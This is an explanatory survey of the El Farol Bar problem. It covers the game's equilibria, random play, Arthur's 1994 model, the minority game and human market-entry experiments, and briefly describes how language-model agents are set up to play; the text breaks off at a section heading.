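# The El Farol Bar Problem as a Test of Coordination among Language-Model Agents

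## The El Farol game: rules, equilibria and random play

The El Farol Bar problem comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each member of a fixed group decides whether to spend the evening at a small bar, and they all decide at the same time without consulting one another. Those who go have a better time than they would have had at home, unless too many people turn up, in which case they have a worse one. The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), and economists, physicists and computer scientists have since used it as a simple model of road traffic, computer networks and other resources that become less useful when crowded. Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the customers.

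El Farol is a bar on Canyon Road in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to have Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur recalls in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a page on his website, that people went if they expected few others and stayed at home if they expected a crowd. He wanted an easily stated "toy problem" to show economists a situation that pure deduction does not settle. In his version, 100 people decide each week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They make no agreements beforehand, past visits do not affect how much anyone wants to go, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

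### The rules

The El Farol game has N players, who each choose in every round whether to go to the bar or stay home. The bar's capacity, C, is the largest attendance at which going is still better than staying. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, writes the payoffs as G for a good night at the bar, B for a crowded one and S for an evening at home, with G > S > B. A round in which attendance exceeds capacity is an overload.

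Authors differ on whether a night exactly at capacity counts as crowded. Arthur's players go if they expect fewer than 60 people and stay home if they expect more than 60, which leaves a night of exactly 60 undecided. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, count such a night as a good one, which matches the definition of capacity above. A more serious difference is the payoff for staying home. For Polenakis and colleagues it is always zero, between the positive payoff of a good night and the negative payoff of a bad one. In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), staying home earns +1 if the bar is crowded and −1 if there was room, so a player has no safe option.

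All the arithmetic below uses one small case, in which ten players share a bar with a capacity of six. A player who goes to the bar gets 10 if it is not crowded and 0 if it is. A player who stays at home gets 5, whatever the others do. These values come from Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), who gave them to ten copies of a language model in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*

Players in the El Farol game gain by choosing differently from one another, which game theorists call anti-coordination. Most familiar coordination problems instead reward people for doing the same thing, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. Kets's *The Costs of Miscoordination* treats the bar as one instance of a wider question, how people divide a scarce resource.

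### Why a shared forecast defeats itself

Suppose all ten players have the same forecast of how many others will come. If the forecast is five or fewer, each player expects a place to spare, and all ten go. If it is six or more, each expects the bar to be full, and nobody goes. Any shared forecast from zero to nine is therefore wrong. Arthur wrote that "if all believe few will go, all will go", and later compared this to the liar's paradox, because holding the belief makes it false.

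A forecast stated as a probability has nearly the same problem. In *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, Farago, Greenwald and Hall suppose that players learn how likely the bar is to have room, and that going is worthwhile when the chance is above one half. If they all come to believe the chance is above one half, they all go and there is never room, while if they all settle on a chance below one half, nobody goes and there is always room. Since both beliefs turn out to be wrong, the only one left is a chance of exactly one half, which makes the players indifferent between going and staying home.

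Arthur concluded that the problem has no deductively rational solution and that players' expectations must differ. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, disputes this. He points out that players cannot share a correct forecast of definite actions, but they can share a correct forecast that gives each player a probability of going, provided they then go with those probabilities. Zambrano's logic is right, but it gives Arthur's players limited help because the game has a great many self-consistent outcomes, and a player reasoning alone cannot tell which one the others have in mind.

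### The equilibria of the ten-player game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a pure equilibrium, no player randomises.

In the example's pure equilibria, exactly six of the ten players go to the bar. Each of the six earns 10 and would drop to 5 by staying home. Each of the other four earns 5 and would earn 0 by going, as the seventh guest, so nobody gains by switching. No other attendance is an equilibrium, because with five or fewer at the bar, someone at home could raise their payoff from 5 to 10 by going, and with seven or more, any guest could raise theirs from 0 to 5 by staying home. There are 10!/(6!·4!) = 210 ways to pick the six. Whitehead gives the general count, N!/(C!(N−C)!), and notes how fast it grows. For Arthur's bar, with 60 goers out of 100, it exceeds 10^28.

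An equilibrium is symmetric if every player does the same thing, and none of the 210 pure equilibria is. The only two symmetric outcomes without randomising are all ten staying at home, when any one of them would do better to go, and all ten going, when any one of them would do better to stay at home. Huang and colleagues write that the game has no pure equilibrium, but this is true only of symmetric ones. The symmetric case matters most for players who are exact copies of one another. Copies that follow one fixed rule and see the same attendance figures must all go or all stay at home, and neither is an equilibrium. Symmetry breaking is whatever leads identical players with identical information to act differently, and the simplest example is a private coin toss.

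This brings in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every player goes with the same probability p. Take one player and suppose that the nine others each go, independently, with probability p. If she goes, she has a good night when at most five of the nine are there. Her expected payoff from going is therefore

10 × P(at most 5 of the 9 others go).

Staying at home pays 5 for certain. If going paid more, she would always go, and if it paid less she would never go. She is willing to leave the matter to chance only when the two are equal, that is, when

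P(at most 5 of the 9 others go) = 1/2.

The left-hand side is a binomial sum, (1−p)^9 + 9p(1−p)^8 + … + 126p^5(1−p)^4. It falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so it equals one half at exactly one value of p. The sum is about 0.517 at p = 0.60 and about 0.492 at p = 0.61, so the solution is close to 0.607.

For any payoffs, Whitehead's condition is that the probability of finding at most C−1 of the N−1 others at the bar must equal (S−B)/(G−B). The equilibrium therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the capacity. If staying home were worth 8 instead of 5, the equilibrium probability in the example would fall to about 0.47, and if staying home were worth 2, the probability would rise to about 0.73. Huang and colleagues give the equilibrium as 60 percent, which is the capacity as a share of the group. This is a good approximation for their payoffs, but it would be a poor one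 if staying home were worth much more or much less.

In other equilibria, some players randomise and others do not. *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment* (Bell, 1999) proved that all players who randomise must go with the same probability. Suppose one of the ten players always goes and the rest know it. The other nine are in equilibrium if each goes with a probability of about 0.56. They still earn 5 each, while the player who always goes earns about 6.2 because the others go less often. A player can therefore benefit from being known to always go, as long as not too many others are known for the same thing.

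### What coordination is worth

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each of the ten players earns 5 on average, because going must have the same expected payoff as staying, and staying yields 5. On average, the players do no better than they would if there were no bar.

Average attendance is 6.07, very close to the bar's capacity of six, but the bar is exactly full on only one night in four. About 40 percent of nights are overloaded, and every guest earns nothing. On another 35 percent or so, some places go unused. When a seventh guest comes, he earns 5 less than if he had stayed home, and each of the other six earns 10 less. A player who considers only his own payoff ignores the loss to the others.

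In each pure equilibrium, six players earn 10 and four earn 5, for a total of 80 and an average of 8. No other level of attendance gives a higher total, but four players earn half as much as the other six. Farago and colleagues describe the dilemma as a choice between the pure equilibria, which are efficient but unfair, and the symmetric mixed equilibrium, which is fair but inefficient.

In a repeated game the players can escape the dilemma by taking turns. If the ten form five pairs and two pairs stay at home each night in rotation, every pair misses two nights out of five. Each player then has three good nights and two at home, for an average payoff of (3 × 10 + 2 × 5)/5 = 8. The arrangement also needs no enforcement, because exactly six go each night and nobody can gain that night by changing their choice.

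Coordination is worth three points per player per round here, the difference between 8 and 5. A rotation requires each player to know his own place in the order and to trust that the others are following the same order. Neither the rules nor the weekly attendance totals provide that knowledge or trust. If an outsider drew six names each night and told everyone the result, the players could expect 8 each without a rotation. Without an outsider, conversation or names, they have to find some other way to become different from one another.

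### Capacity-matching random play

Players who cannot arrange turns can still toss coins, and a natural choice is to go with probability C/N. Mori and Johnson use this rule as the yardstick for their language models. In capacity-matching random play every player goes independently with probability C/N, so that expected attendance equals capacity. Attendance A then follows a binomial distribution with mean C and standard deviation √(C(1−C/N)). The overload rate is

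P(A > C) = 1 − Σ (N choose a) · p^a · (1−p)^(N−a), where the sum runs from a = 0 to C and p = C/N.

For Arthur's numbers, N = 100 and C = 60, the standard deviation is about 4.9 and the overload rate is about 46 percent. If a night with exactly 60 guests also counts as crowded, the rate rises to about 54 percent, so it is worth checking whether two studies define crowding the same way before comparing them. In the ten-player example, the rate is about 38 percent. As the group grows with C/N held fixed, the rate rises towards one half, while the typical overshoot shrinks relative to the bar's capacity. The overload rate does not measure the size of the overshoot, since a night with 61 guests and a night with 100 each count as one overload.

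Capacity-matching random play is easily confused with the symmetric mixed equilibrium because the probabilities of going are so close, at 0.600 and 0.607 in the example. The capacity-matching probability depends on capacity alone, and using it is not in general an equilibrium. If everyone goes with probability 0.600, the expected payoff is about 5.17 for going and 5 for staying home, so each player would prefer to go every time.

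The capacity-matching probability also isn't the best common probability for the players' own payoffs. In the example, the best probability is near 0.39, where the bar is crowded on only about one night in twenty and the average payoff reaches 6.6. Farago and colleagues found the same pattern for 100 players and a capacity of 60, with payoffs of +1 for a good night, −1 for a crowded one and 0 for staying at home. The group's total payoff was 0.5 when everyone went with probability 0.6 and 47.8 when everyone went with probability 0.5, out of a possible 60. Under Mori and Johnson's payoffs, the best probability is higher than the capacity-matching one. With three players and one place, capacity matching means a probability of 1/3 and an overload rate of 25.9 percent, but the expected number of winners is greatest at 1/2, where the overload rate is 50 percent. Their agents were instructed to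 maximise payoff, whereas the capacity-matching benchmark measures safety from overload.

All these figures assume that the coins are independent. If all ten players instead watched a single coin that came up heads with probability 0.6, and went whenever it did, average attendance would still be six. But the bar would be crowded on 60 percent of nights and empty on the rest, and the average payoff would be 2.

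### Three aims that come apart

For a group of players, doing well at El Farol can mean at least three things: average attendance is near capacity, overloads are few, or the places are fairly divided. The table shows the ten-player example under the ways of playing described so far.

| Way of playing | Average attendance | Overload rate | Average payoff | Division of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
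| The same six always go | 6 | 0% | 8 | Six get 10, four get 5 |
| Six go in rotation | 6 | 0% | 8 | Equal |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium (p ≈ 0.607) | 6.07 | 40% | 5 | Equal in the long run |
| Capacity-matching random play (p = 0.6) | 6 | 38% | 5.1 | Equal in the long run |
| Best common probability (p ≈ 0.39) | 3.9 | 5% | 6.6 | Equal in the long run |
| All follow one coin (60% heads) | 6 | 60% | 2 | Equal |

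Average attendance is the weakest of the three tests, because four of the six rows average exactly six but their payoffs range from 2 to 8. The overload rate shows the problem with the single coin, but it is also low when people hardly go out, and zero when the bar is always empty. Neither figure measures whether the same people always get the places.

Researchers began to treat fairness as an aim in its own right only later. In *Coordination in the El Farol Bar problem*, Chen and Gostoli (2013) proposed a "two-dimensional" version of the problem that covers how places are distributed as well as how efficiently the bar is used. In a follow-up, *On the complexity of the El Farol Bar game* (2016), they call an outcome that is both fair and efficient a "good-society equilibrium". The rotation is one example. Fairness also depends on the time scale. Random players have equal shares in the long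 run, but over a few dozen rounds some will be luckier than others, so Mori and Johnson record the longest stretch each agent goes without a place and how successes vary across agents.

### Language models as players

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of its situation, called a prompt, from a researcher's software, which carries out the model's reply as an action. Mori and Johnson's prompt gives the number of players, the capacity, the meaning of a good and a bad outcome, and the goal of earning as much as possible over many rounds, though some experimenters leave the goal out. It also lists attendance in the last five to ten rounds and the agent's own recent results. The model replies with "go" or "stay", a level of confidence and a short reason.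 The software then counts the goers, works out the payoffs and writes them into the next prompt. The agent's only information about earlier rounds is what the software includes in the prompt. Ten players can be ten separate conversations with the same model, differing only in their prompts and in the randomness with which the software picks each next word. Experimenters can reduce that randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so ten copies with the same prompt will all go to the bar or all stay at home, barring small computational accidents.

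## Simulated players: Arthur's 1994 model and the minority game

A computer program that plays El Farol needs a rule for turning past attendance into a decision, and players who share one rule all act alike. To avoid this, Arthur in 1994 gave each simulated player a different small set of forecasting methods and had it use whichever had been predicting well. Physicists later simplified his model into the minority game, in which they could measure how much the players benefited from their differences.

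### Reasoning by induction

Economists usually assume that people reason by perfect deduction, and Arthur built his model to show them an alternative. He gave two reasons why deduction fails in complicated situations. First, people's capacity for logic is limited. They can solve tic-tac-toe completely, but not draughts, let alone chess. Second, even a perfectly logical player can't count on the others being perfectly logical, so she has to guess what they believe, including what they believe about her. In the bar problem, many forecasting models fit the past attendance figures equally well, and she can't choose among them without knowing which ones the others are using.

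Arthur drew on psychology to describe what people do instead, which he called inductive reasoning. They look for patterns, form several working hypotheses, act on the one with the best record and replace it when it stops working. A chess player who thinks she recognises her opponent's opening will plan around it until the moves no longer fit. People trust a hypothesis because it has worked before, not because they have proved it, so they drop it only after repeated failures outweigh its past success.

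### The algorithm

To simulate his 100 players, Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, which are rules that forecast the coming week's attendance from recent figures. He copied them many times to make what he called an "alphabet soup", then randomly dealt each player a fixed number of copies, for example 6, 12 or 23.

Each week, every player checks which of her predictors has lately been the most accurate. Arthur calls this her active predictor, and she goes if it forecasts fewer than 60 people. The program counts the guests, gives everyone the total and updates the accuracy record of every predictor, including those nobody acted on. Players never receive new predictors, and nothing is random after the predictors are dealt.

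Arthur illustrates the predictors with 14 weeks of made-up attendance: 44, 78, 56, 15, 23, 67, 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The table follows six of his predictors through the next two weeks, assuming 63 people turn up in week 15. Arthur does not specify how players measure accuracy, so the table uses the average error over the latest four weeks.

| Predictor | Average error, weeks 11–14 | Forecast for week 15 | Average error, weeks 12–15 | Forecast for week 16 |
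|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 24.8 | 35 | 22.8 | 63 |
| Last week's figure mirrored around 50 | 21.3 | 65 | 17.8 | 37 |
| Always 67 | 28.8 | 67 | 23.0 | 67 |
| Average of the last four weeks | 18.2 | 38 | 19.4 | 44 |
| Same as two weeks ago | 16.0 | 22 | 25.0 | 35 |
| Same as five weeks ago | 19.3 | 76 | 15.8 | 40 |

(Arthur printed 49 for the four-week average, but that is the average of the last eight weeks.)

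Suppose Ana holds the mirror rule, the constant 67 and the five-week rule, while Ben holds last week's figure, the constant 67 and the two-week rule. In week 15 Ana's most accurate predictor is the five-week rule, which gives 76, so she stays at home. Ben's is the two-week rule, which gives 22, so he goes. Attendance is 63, and he has a bad night. His predictor was wrong by 41, so he drops it for last week's figure, which gives 63, and he stays at home in week 16. Ana's predictor was wrong by 13, so she keeps it. For week 16 it gives 40, the attendance in week 11, so she goes.

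Ana and Ben saw the same figures and followed the same procedure, but acted differently in both weeks because they held different predictors. Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if everyone shared one set. If all 100 players held the six predictors in the table, they would all act on the two-week rule in week 15 and go to the bar. By the same arithmetic, all 100 would also go in weeks 16 and 17, and none would go in week 18. Arthur's model breaks this symmetry by giving players different predictors.

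### Attendance around 60

In Arthur's simulations, attendance fluctuated from week to week, but its average always settled at 60. Regular cycles did not last. If several players expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks before, they stayed at home and the cycle disappeared. On average, 40 percent of the active predictors forecast more than 60 people and 60 percent forecast fewer. The predictors in use kept changing while these proportions held, and Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline as its trees are replaced. He got the same results with other kinds of predictors and with different numbers of predictors per player.

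The average attendance and the 40/60 split are the same finding, since a player goes exactly when her active predictor forecasts fewer than 60. Arthur explained it by feedback. Suppose 70 percent of the active predictors forecast more than 60 people for some time. Only about 30 people would come, so the high forecasts would be badly wrong and forecasts near 30 would be nearly right. Players would switch to the low forecasts, and attendance would rise. Arthur admitted it seemed hard to make this argument mathematically exact. The argument also requires some variety in the pool, because if every predictor forecast fewer than 60, all 100 players would come every week.

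Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol* (2003), call the convergence of average attendance "trivial". If a predictor can be any function from past attendances to a number between 0 and 100, and players draw theirs at random, just under 60 percent of the forecasts will be below 60. Players will then go just under 60 percent of the time without having learned anything. Arthur didn't draw his predictors this way, and he reported that many of them could lean towards high forecasts without changing the result, so feedback probably contributed to the convergence in his model. But average attendance is a weak test, as the example of the single coin showed. Challet and colleagues argue that players should be judged by whether they can make the swings around capacity smaller than random players would.

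The two models also score predictors differently. Arthur's players prefer predictors whose forecasts are close to actual attendance, while Challet and colleagues reward a predictor for putting attendance on the correct side of capacity, however far off its number is. If capacity is 60 and 59 people come, Arthur's players would prefer a forecast of 61 to a forecast of 5, even though they would have stayed home on a good night by following the first and correctly gone to the bar by following the second.

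### Zambrano's reply

Arthur noticed that his 40/60 split is also a Nash equilibrium when the problem is treated purely as a forecasting game, with each player forecasting a crowd with probability 0.4 and a free place with probability 0.6. He did not think this explained his result, because his players had no information about equilibria and he could not see why their rules of thumb should lead to one.

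Zambrano (2004) showed mathematically that the players' method of learning makes the distribution of attendance resemble those of the game's equilibria. In every equilibrium of his version of the game, all the players randomise. He uses this to explain why attendance in Arthur's simulation looks random although the program is deterministic.

That leaves out the pure equilibria, but Arthur's players could not easily stay in one, because they choose their predictors by accuracy and not by how much they enjoy themselves. If the same 59 people always went, the other 41 would be staying at home because their predictors forecast a crowd that never came. Any of them who held the same-as-last-week predictor would find it exactly right, switch to it and go.

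Zambrano's result overturns one of Arthur's conclusions. The weekly totals alone cannot show whether the players were reasoning inductively or playing an equilibrium, so the pattern is not evidence that game theory has failed. Arthur's claim about how players produce that pattern still stands. A player in equilibrium has to work out the right probability of attending and rely on the others to use theirs, whereas Arthur's players need only a few rules of thumb and a list of past totals.

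The agreement with equilibrium play is also looser for the swings than for the average. Johnson, Hart and Hui, in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* (1998), simulated a bar like Arthur's with a pool of 60 predictors. They compared the swings with those of capacity-matching random play, which turned out to be a poor approximation. The reason is that everyone whose active predictor is the same goes or stays at home together. If V is the number of predictors in the pool and s the number each player holds, Johnson and colleagues estimate that the r-th most popular predictor is in use by about

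N × (s/V) × (1 − s/V)^(r−1)

players. They then treat each such group as a single player who tosses one coin for all its members, and this version matched their simulations well.

For 100 players, a capacity of 60 and six predictors each, the formula gives a largest group of ten players. The standard deviation of attendance is about 11, compared with 4.9 for independent players. If each player holds 23 predictors, the largest group has 38 members and the standard deviation is about 24. Players with more predictors are more likely to rank the same one first.

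### The rules of the minority game

Arthur's model is hard to analyse in general because almost anything can serve as a predictor. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), the physicists Challet and Zhang proposed a simpler version. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, 0 or 1, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point. The players then learn which side won, but not by how much. With 101 players, a round can have at most 50 winners and may have only one.

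Each player remembers the winning sides of the last m rounds. A memory of m = 3 gives 2^3 = 8 possible histories, from 000 to 111. A strategy is a table with one choice for every history, like this one from Challet and Zhang:

| History | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the eight cells has two possible entries, so there are 2^8 = 256 strategies with a memory of three rounds. A memory of m rounds gives 2^(2^m) strategies, which is 16 for m = 2 and more than four billion for m = 5. At the start, each player receives a few strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game.

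Suppose side 0 won three rounds ago and side 1 won the last two. The history is 011, and a player using the table above chooses side 1. If side 1 is the smaller side, she wins a real point. Every strategy with a 1 under 011 also gains a virtual point, whether or not its owner used it. The oldest result then drops out, the history becomes 111, and each player uses whichever of her strategies has the most virtual points. This is Arthur's procedure with simpler forecasts.

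Volatility measures how well the group does. It is the variance of the net vote divided by the number of players, where the net vote is the sum of all choices, with one side counted as +1 and the other as −1. If 60 of 101 players pick the +1 side, the net vote is 60 − 41 = 19. Volatility equals 1 if everyone tosses a fair coin, and a lower value means larger minorities and so more winners. Several of the physicists count the players on one side instead, which makes the variance a quarter as large.

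### Memory and the size of the group

Challet and Zhang ran the game with 1,001 players and found that the swings were smaller with a memory of eight rounds than with six, and smaller still with ten. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (1997), found that longer memory helps only up to a point. They gave 101 players two strategies each and ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds at each memory length. With short memories, the players did far worse than coin-tossers. They did best with a memory of six, when the swings were smaller than coin-tossers would produce. With longer memories, their results gradually approached those of coin-tossers.

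Savit and colleagues repeated this for groups of 11 to 1,001 players. Volatility depended almost entirely on 2^m/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players, and was lowest when this ratio was about 0.5. De Martino and Marsili's *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* (2006) reviews a later mathematical treatment of very large groups, in which the minimum is at 0.34 when each player has two strategies. For 101 players, a memory of five gives a ratio of 0.32 and a memory of six gives 0.63. A group ten times as large needs about three more rounds of memory to stay at the same ratio.

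Below the minimum, volatility rises roughly in proportion to N/2^m. Savit and colleagues explain this by following a single history in a large group with short memories. When the history first comes up, the strategies have no relevant record, so about half the players pick each side. If side 1 wins narrowly, every strategy that chose side 1 after this history gains a point, and players prefer those strategies when the history comes up again. A player with two random strategies has a three-in-four chance of holding at least one of them, so about 75 percent of the players choose side 1, and side 0 wins easily. The strategies that chose side 0 then gain a point, which cancels the lead of the strategies that chose side 1, and the group splits roughly evenly the third time the history comes up.

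If three quarters of 101 players crowded onto one side every second time each history appeared, the volatility would be about 13. Each player has learned a correct lesson from the last round, but too many have learned the same one, and they have too few different tables for acting on it.

The crowding also removes any pattern the players could have learned. In games with short memories, Savit and colleagues found that each history was followed equally often by a win for either side, and no player won more than half the time in the long run. With 101 players and a memory of four rounds, the record of winning sides contained a pattern, but only in strings of five or more results, which were too long for the players to remember. With a memory of six or more rounds, the histories helped predict the next winning side, and some players won more than half their rounds.

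De Martino and Marsili report that the swings stay about the same if every player receives the same made-up random history instead of the true one. This result counts against reading Challet and Zhang's phrase "larger brains" to mean that better-informed players coordinate better. The history therefore works mainly as a public signal that sorts rounds into different types. With more types, two players' tables can differ in more ways.

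These results carry over to the bar. In Challet and colleagues' version of El Farol, players remember only whether the bar was overcrowded on each of the last m nights, and each entry in their tables is equally likely to be "go" or "stay home". With a capacity of 60 and a memory of two, groups of about 120 players wasted more than players who went at random.

### Crowds and anticrowds

Johnson and colleagues explain the whole curve by counting how many players use each strategy. Players using the same strategy form a crowd, because they all choose the same side. Johnson and colleagues call the players using the opposite strategy, which has a 0 wherever the first has a 1, an anticrowd. The anticrowd takes the other side whatever the history, so only the difference in size between the two groups affects the swings.

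Johnson and colleagues calculate that a block of n people contributes n²/4 to the variance of attendance on one side. If a crowd of 30 faces an anticrowd of 25, the two groups together disturb attendance only as much as a block of five people would, contributing 25/4, or about 6. The same 55 people would contribute about 14 if they tossed separate coins, and the crowd of 30 would contribute 225 if nobody opposed it.

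The number of possible tables is enormous, but most differ only slightly from many others, so Johnson and colleagues reduce them to 2 × 2^m clearly distinct strategies. With a memory of two, 101 players share eight strategies. Most players hold a strategy close to the current best one and use it, while very few are stuck with its opposite, so the crowds are large, the anticrowds are small, and volatility is high. With a memory of six, there are 128 strategies, slightly more than the number of players. Some players now hold only poor strategies and have to use them, which cancels out part of the crowd. With a memory of ten, there are 2,048 strategies, so two players are unlikely to hold either the same strategy or opposite ones, and the group behaves much like 101 separate coin-tossers. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* (2002), a longer account, also attributes the minimum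 in volatility to crowds that shrink and anticrowds that grow as memory lengthens, until opposing strategies become too rare to cancel.

On this account, a group can beat coin-tossing without anyone trying to help it, but only if some members use strategies that have done badly. Giving players too many strategies also removes the benefit. In Johnson and colleagues' calculations, the minimum in volatility fades as the number of strategies per player grows, because fewer players are left without a good one. In Challet and Zhang's simulations of 1,001 players with a memory of five, players also generally won less often as the number of strategies per player rose from two to nine. Players with more strategies switched between them more often, and frequent switchers tended to do worse.

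### Why differences between players help

De Martino and Marsili describe a simpler minority game with no histories or strategy tables. Each player has a leaning, Δ, towards one side. A player with zero leaning is equally likely to pick either side, and a stronger leaning makes her more likely to pick the side she favours. After each round, all players change their leanings by the same amount, −Γ × A/N, where Γ is the learning rate, A is the net vote and N is the number of players. This shifts everyone away from the side that was too full. The players differ only in their starting leanings.

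If the leanings settle down, the volatility is

1 − average of tanh²(Δ),

where the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns a leaning into a player's average choice between −1 and +1. A player with a strong leaning is predictable and adds little to the swings. When all the players start at zero they stay at zero, and the volatility is 1, as with coins. If half of them start at +1 and the other half at −1, each picks her favoured side 88 percent of the time and the volatility falls to about 0.42.

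The leanings settle only if the learning rate, Γ, is less than 2 divided by this volatility. The limit is 2 for identical players and about 4.8 for the divided group, so players who learn faster need to start with leanings that are further apart. Above the limit, the players overcorrect together, first to one side and then to the other, and the volatility grows in proportion to the size of the group.

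Challet and Zhang tested the effect of sameness among players more directly by periodically replacing the worst player with a copy of the best one, which inherited the strategies but started with no virtual points. When they gave each copy one new random strategy, the swings shrank over time and the average player won more. When the copies were exact, the population eventually consisted of clones of a single successful player. Clones created at different times could still act differently for a while, because they had different scores for the same strategies. But the result was "tremendous waste", and a strategy set that had beaten a varied population did badly when every player had it.

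### More computation, worse use of the bar

Arthur expected that cleverer players would not change the results qualitatively. He suggested testing this with a program that keeps inventing new predictors and improving them by artificial evolution. David Fogel and colleagues ran such a test in 1999. Attendance averaged 56.32, below the capacity of 60, and fluctuated without settling.

Rand and Stonedahl, in *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort* (2007), varied how much computation the players did. Each of the 100 players had ten strategies, and each strategy was a list of weights for combining the last ten weeks' attendance figures into a forecast. Every week the players improved their strategies with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It favours the strategies that would have forecast the last ten weeks best, combines parts of them into new strategies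 and occasionally changes a weight at random. Rand and Stonedahl ran the algorithm for between 0 and 20 generations a week. With zero generations, the players kept the ten strategies they began with, much as in Arthur's model. Rand and Stonedahl ran each setting 30 times for 500 weeks and took their results from the last 100 weeks of each run.

With no evolution, average attendance was 57.69, below Arthur's 60. With ten generations a week, it was 56.52, close to the figure Fogel's group found. The downward trend over the whole range was statistically significant, although the differences between neighbouring settings often were not.

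Rand and Stonedahl also counted satisfied guests, meaning the people at the bar on nights when it was not overcrowded, because a drop of about one person in average attendance does not necessarily make the players worse off. As computation increased, the number of satisfied guests fell more clearly than average attendance did, and the swings in attendance grew. The players were benefiting less from the bar, and going slightly less often was only part of the reason.

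Rand and Stonedahl suspect that the strategies became too similar. All the players fit their forecasts to the same short record, so the more thoroughly they search, the more likely they are to arrive at similar answers and act together. This agrees with the physicists' finding that longer memory helps in the minority game because it gives players more ways to differ, whereas a longer search through the same ten weeks of data would make them more alike.

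Rand and Stonedahl did not measure how similar the strategies were, though, and they call their results tentative. Players who evolve for more generations each week have also evolved for more generations in total by week 500, so the total might matter more than the number per week. Rand and Stonedahl's early checks suggested otherwise, but they wanted to do more.

They also extrapolate the trend too far, arguing that players with unlimited computing power would average an attendance of 50, either because all would act alike and be as likely to go as to stay, or because their forecasts would split evenly. Neither follows from unlimited computing power, since players who could work out the symmetric mixed equilibrium would average close to 60 with ordinary payoffs. In the experiment, players used the extra computation to fit past attendance more closely, not to work out that 99 other players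 were fitting the same figures. The experiment therefore supports a narrower version of the claim that more capable players can do worse as a group, a claim researchers have since tested on language models.

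## Human players in crowding experiments

People have played crowding games in laboratories since the 1980s, usually for money and without talking to one another. The group often ends up close to an equilibrium, much as attendance in Arthur's simulations settled at 60, but most individual players do not follow the equilibrium strategy. Both findings matter here because researchers have since called some language-model agents "human-like".

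### The market-entry game

Economists have mostly studied crowding through the market-entry game. Each of N players decides, at the same time as the others, whether to enter a market. Staying out pays a fixed amount v, and entering pays

v + r × (c − m),

where m is the number of entrants, c is the market's capacity, and r is the amount each extra entrant takes off every entrant's payoff. Entering is better than staying out only if m is smaller than c.

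Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, gave groups of six students a version with v = $8, r = $2 and c = 2.1. A lone entrant earned $10.20, and each additional entrant lowered the payoff for entering by $2, down to $0.20 if all six entered. In the ten-player El Farol bar, the payoff instead drops at a single threshold, from 10 each for six guests to 0 each for seven. Entrants can also tell from their earnings how crowded the market was, while a guest at the bar gets the same 0 whether seven people came or ten.

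In the pure equilibria of the students' game, two players always enter and four always stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1) = 0.22, which gives 1.32 entrants on average. Duffy and Hopkins note that the expected number of entrants lies between c − 1 and c in every equilibrium, including those in which only some players randomise. As with Arthur's simulated players, the number of entrants alone cannot show whether the players have reached an equilibrium, or which one.

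### Totals that looked like magic

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran early pilot experiments with entry games, and the number of entrants came close to the equilibrium prediction at each capacity. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) quotes his 1988 comment on the result: "to a psychologist, it looks like magic".

Larger experiments gave the same result. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, told groups of 20 the capacity, and the number of entrants quickly came to match it, although the players differed considerably in how they decided. Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, repeatedly varied the capacity over sessions of 100 rounds. Equilibrium predicted the number of entrants very well, but the differences between individuals did not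 shrink with practice. In Erev and Rapoport's *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), 12 people played 20 rounds at a fixed capacity and approached equilibrium quickly even with very little information.

Camerer and colleagues explain this coordination by supposing that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. One example assumes a very large group, a bar with room for 60 percent of it, and an average of 1.5 steps of thinking, which fits many other games.

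- People at step zero toss a coin.
- People at step one assume that everyone else is tossing a coin. They expect the bar to be half full, so they go.
- People at step two believe that 40 percent of the others are at step zero and 60 percent at step one. They expect an attendance of 80 percent and stay at home.
- People at step three also allow for those at step two. They expect 55 percent and go.

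Adding up all the steps gives an attendance of about 59 percent, although none of the players has worked out an equilibrium. The players break the symmetry by reasoning to different depths, and each step partly corrects the errors of the steps below. The coin-tossers go half the time whatever the capacity, so the model predicts too many entrants when capacity is low and too few when it is high. Camerer and colleagues report both errors in experimental data. They also fitted the model to a 12-player game with a sharp threshold and payoffs in the same proportions as the ten-player bar's, and the best fit was about 0.7 steps.

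### Eighteen drivers and two roads

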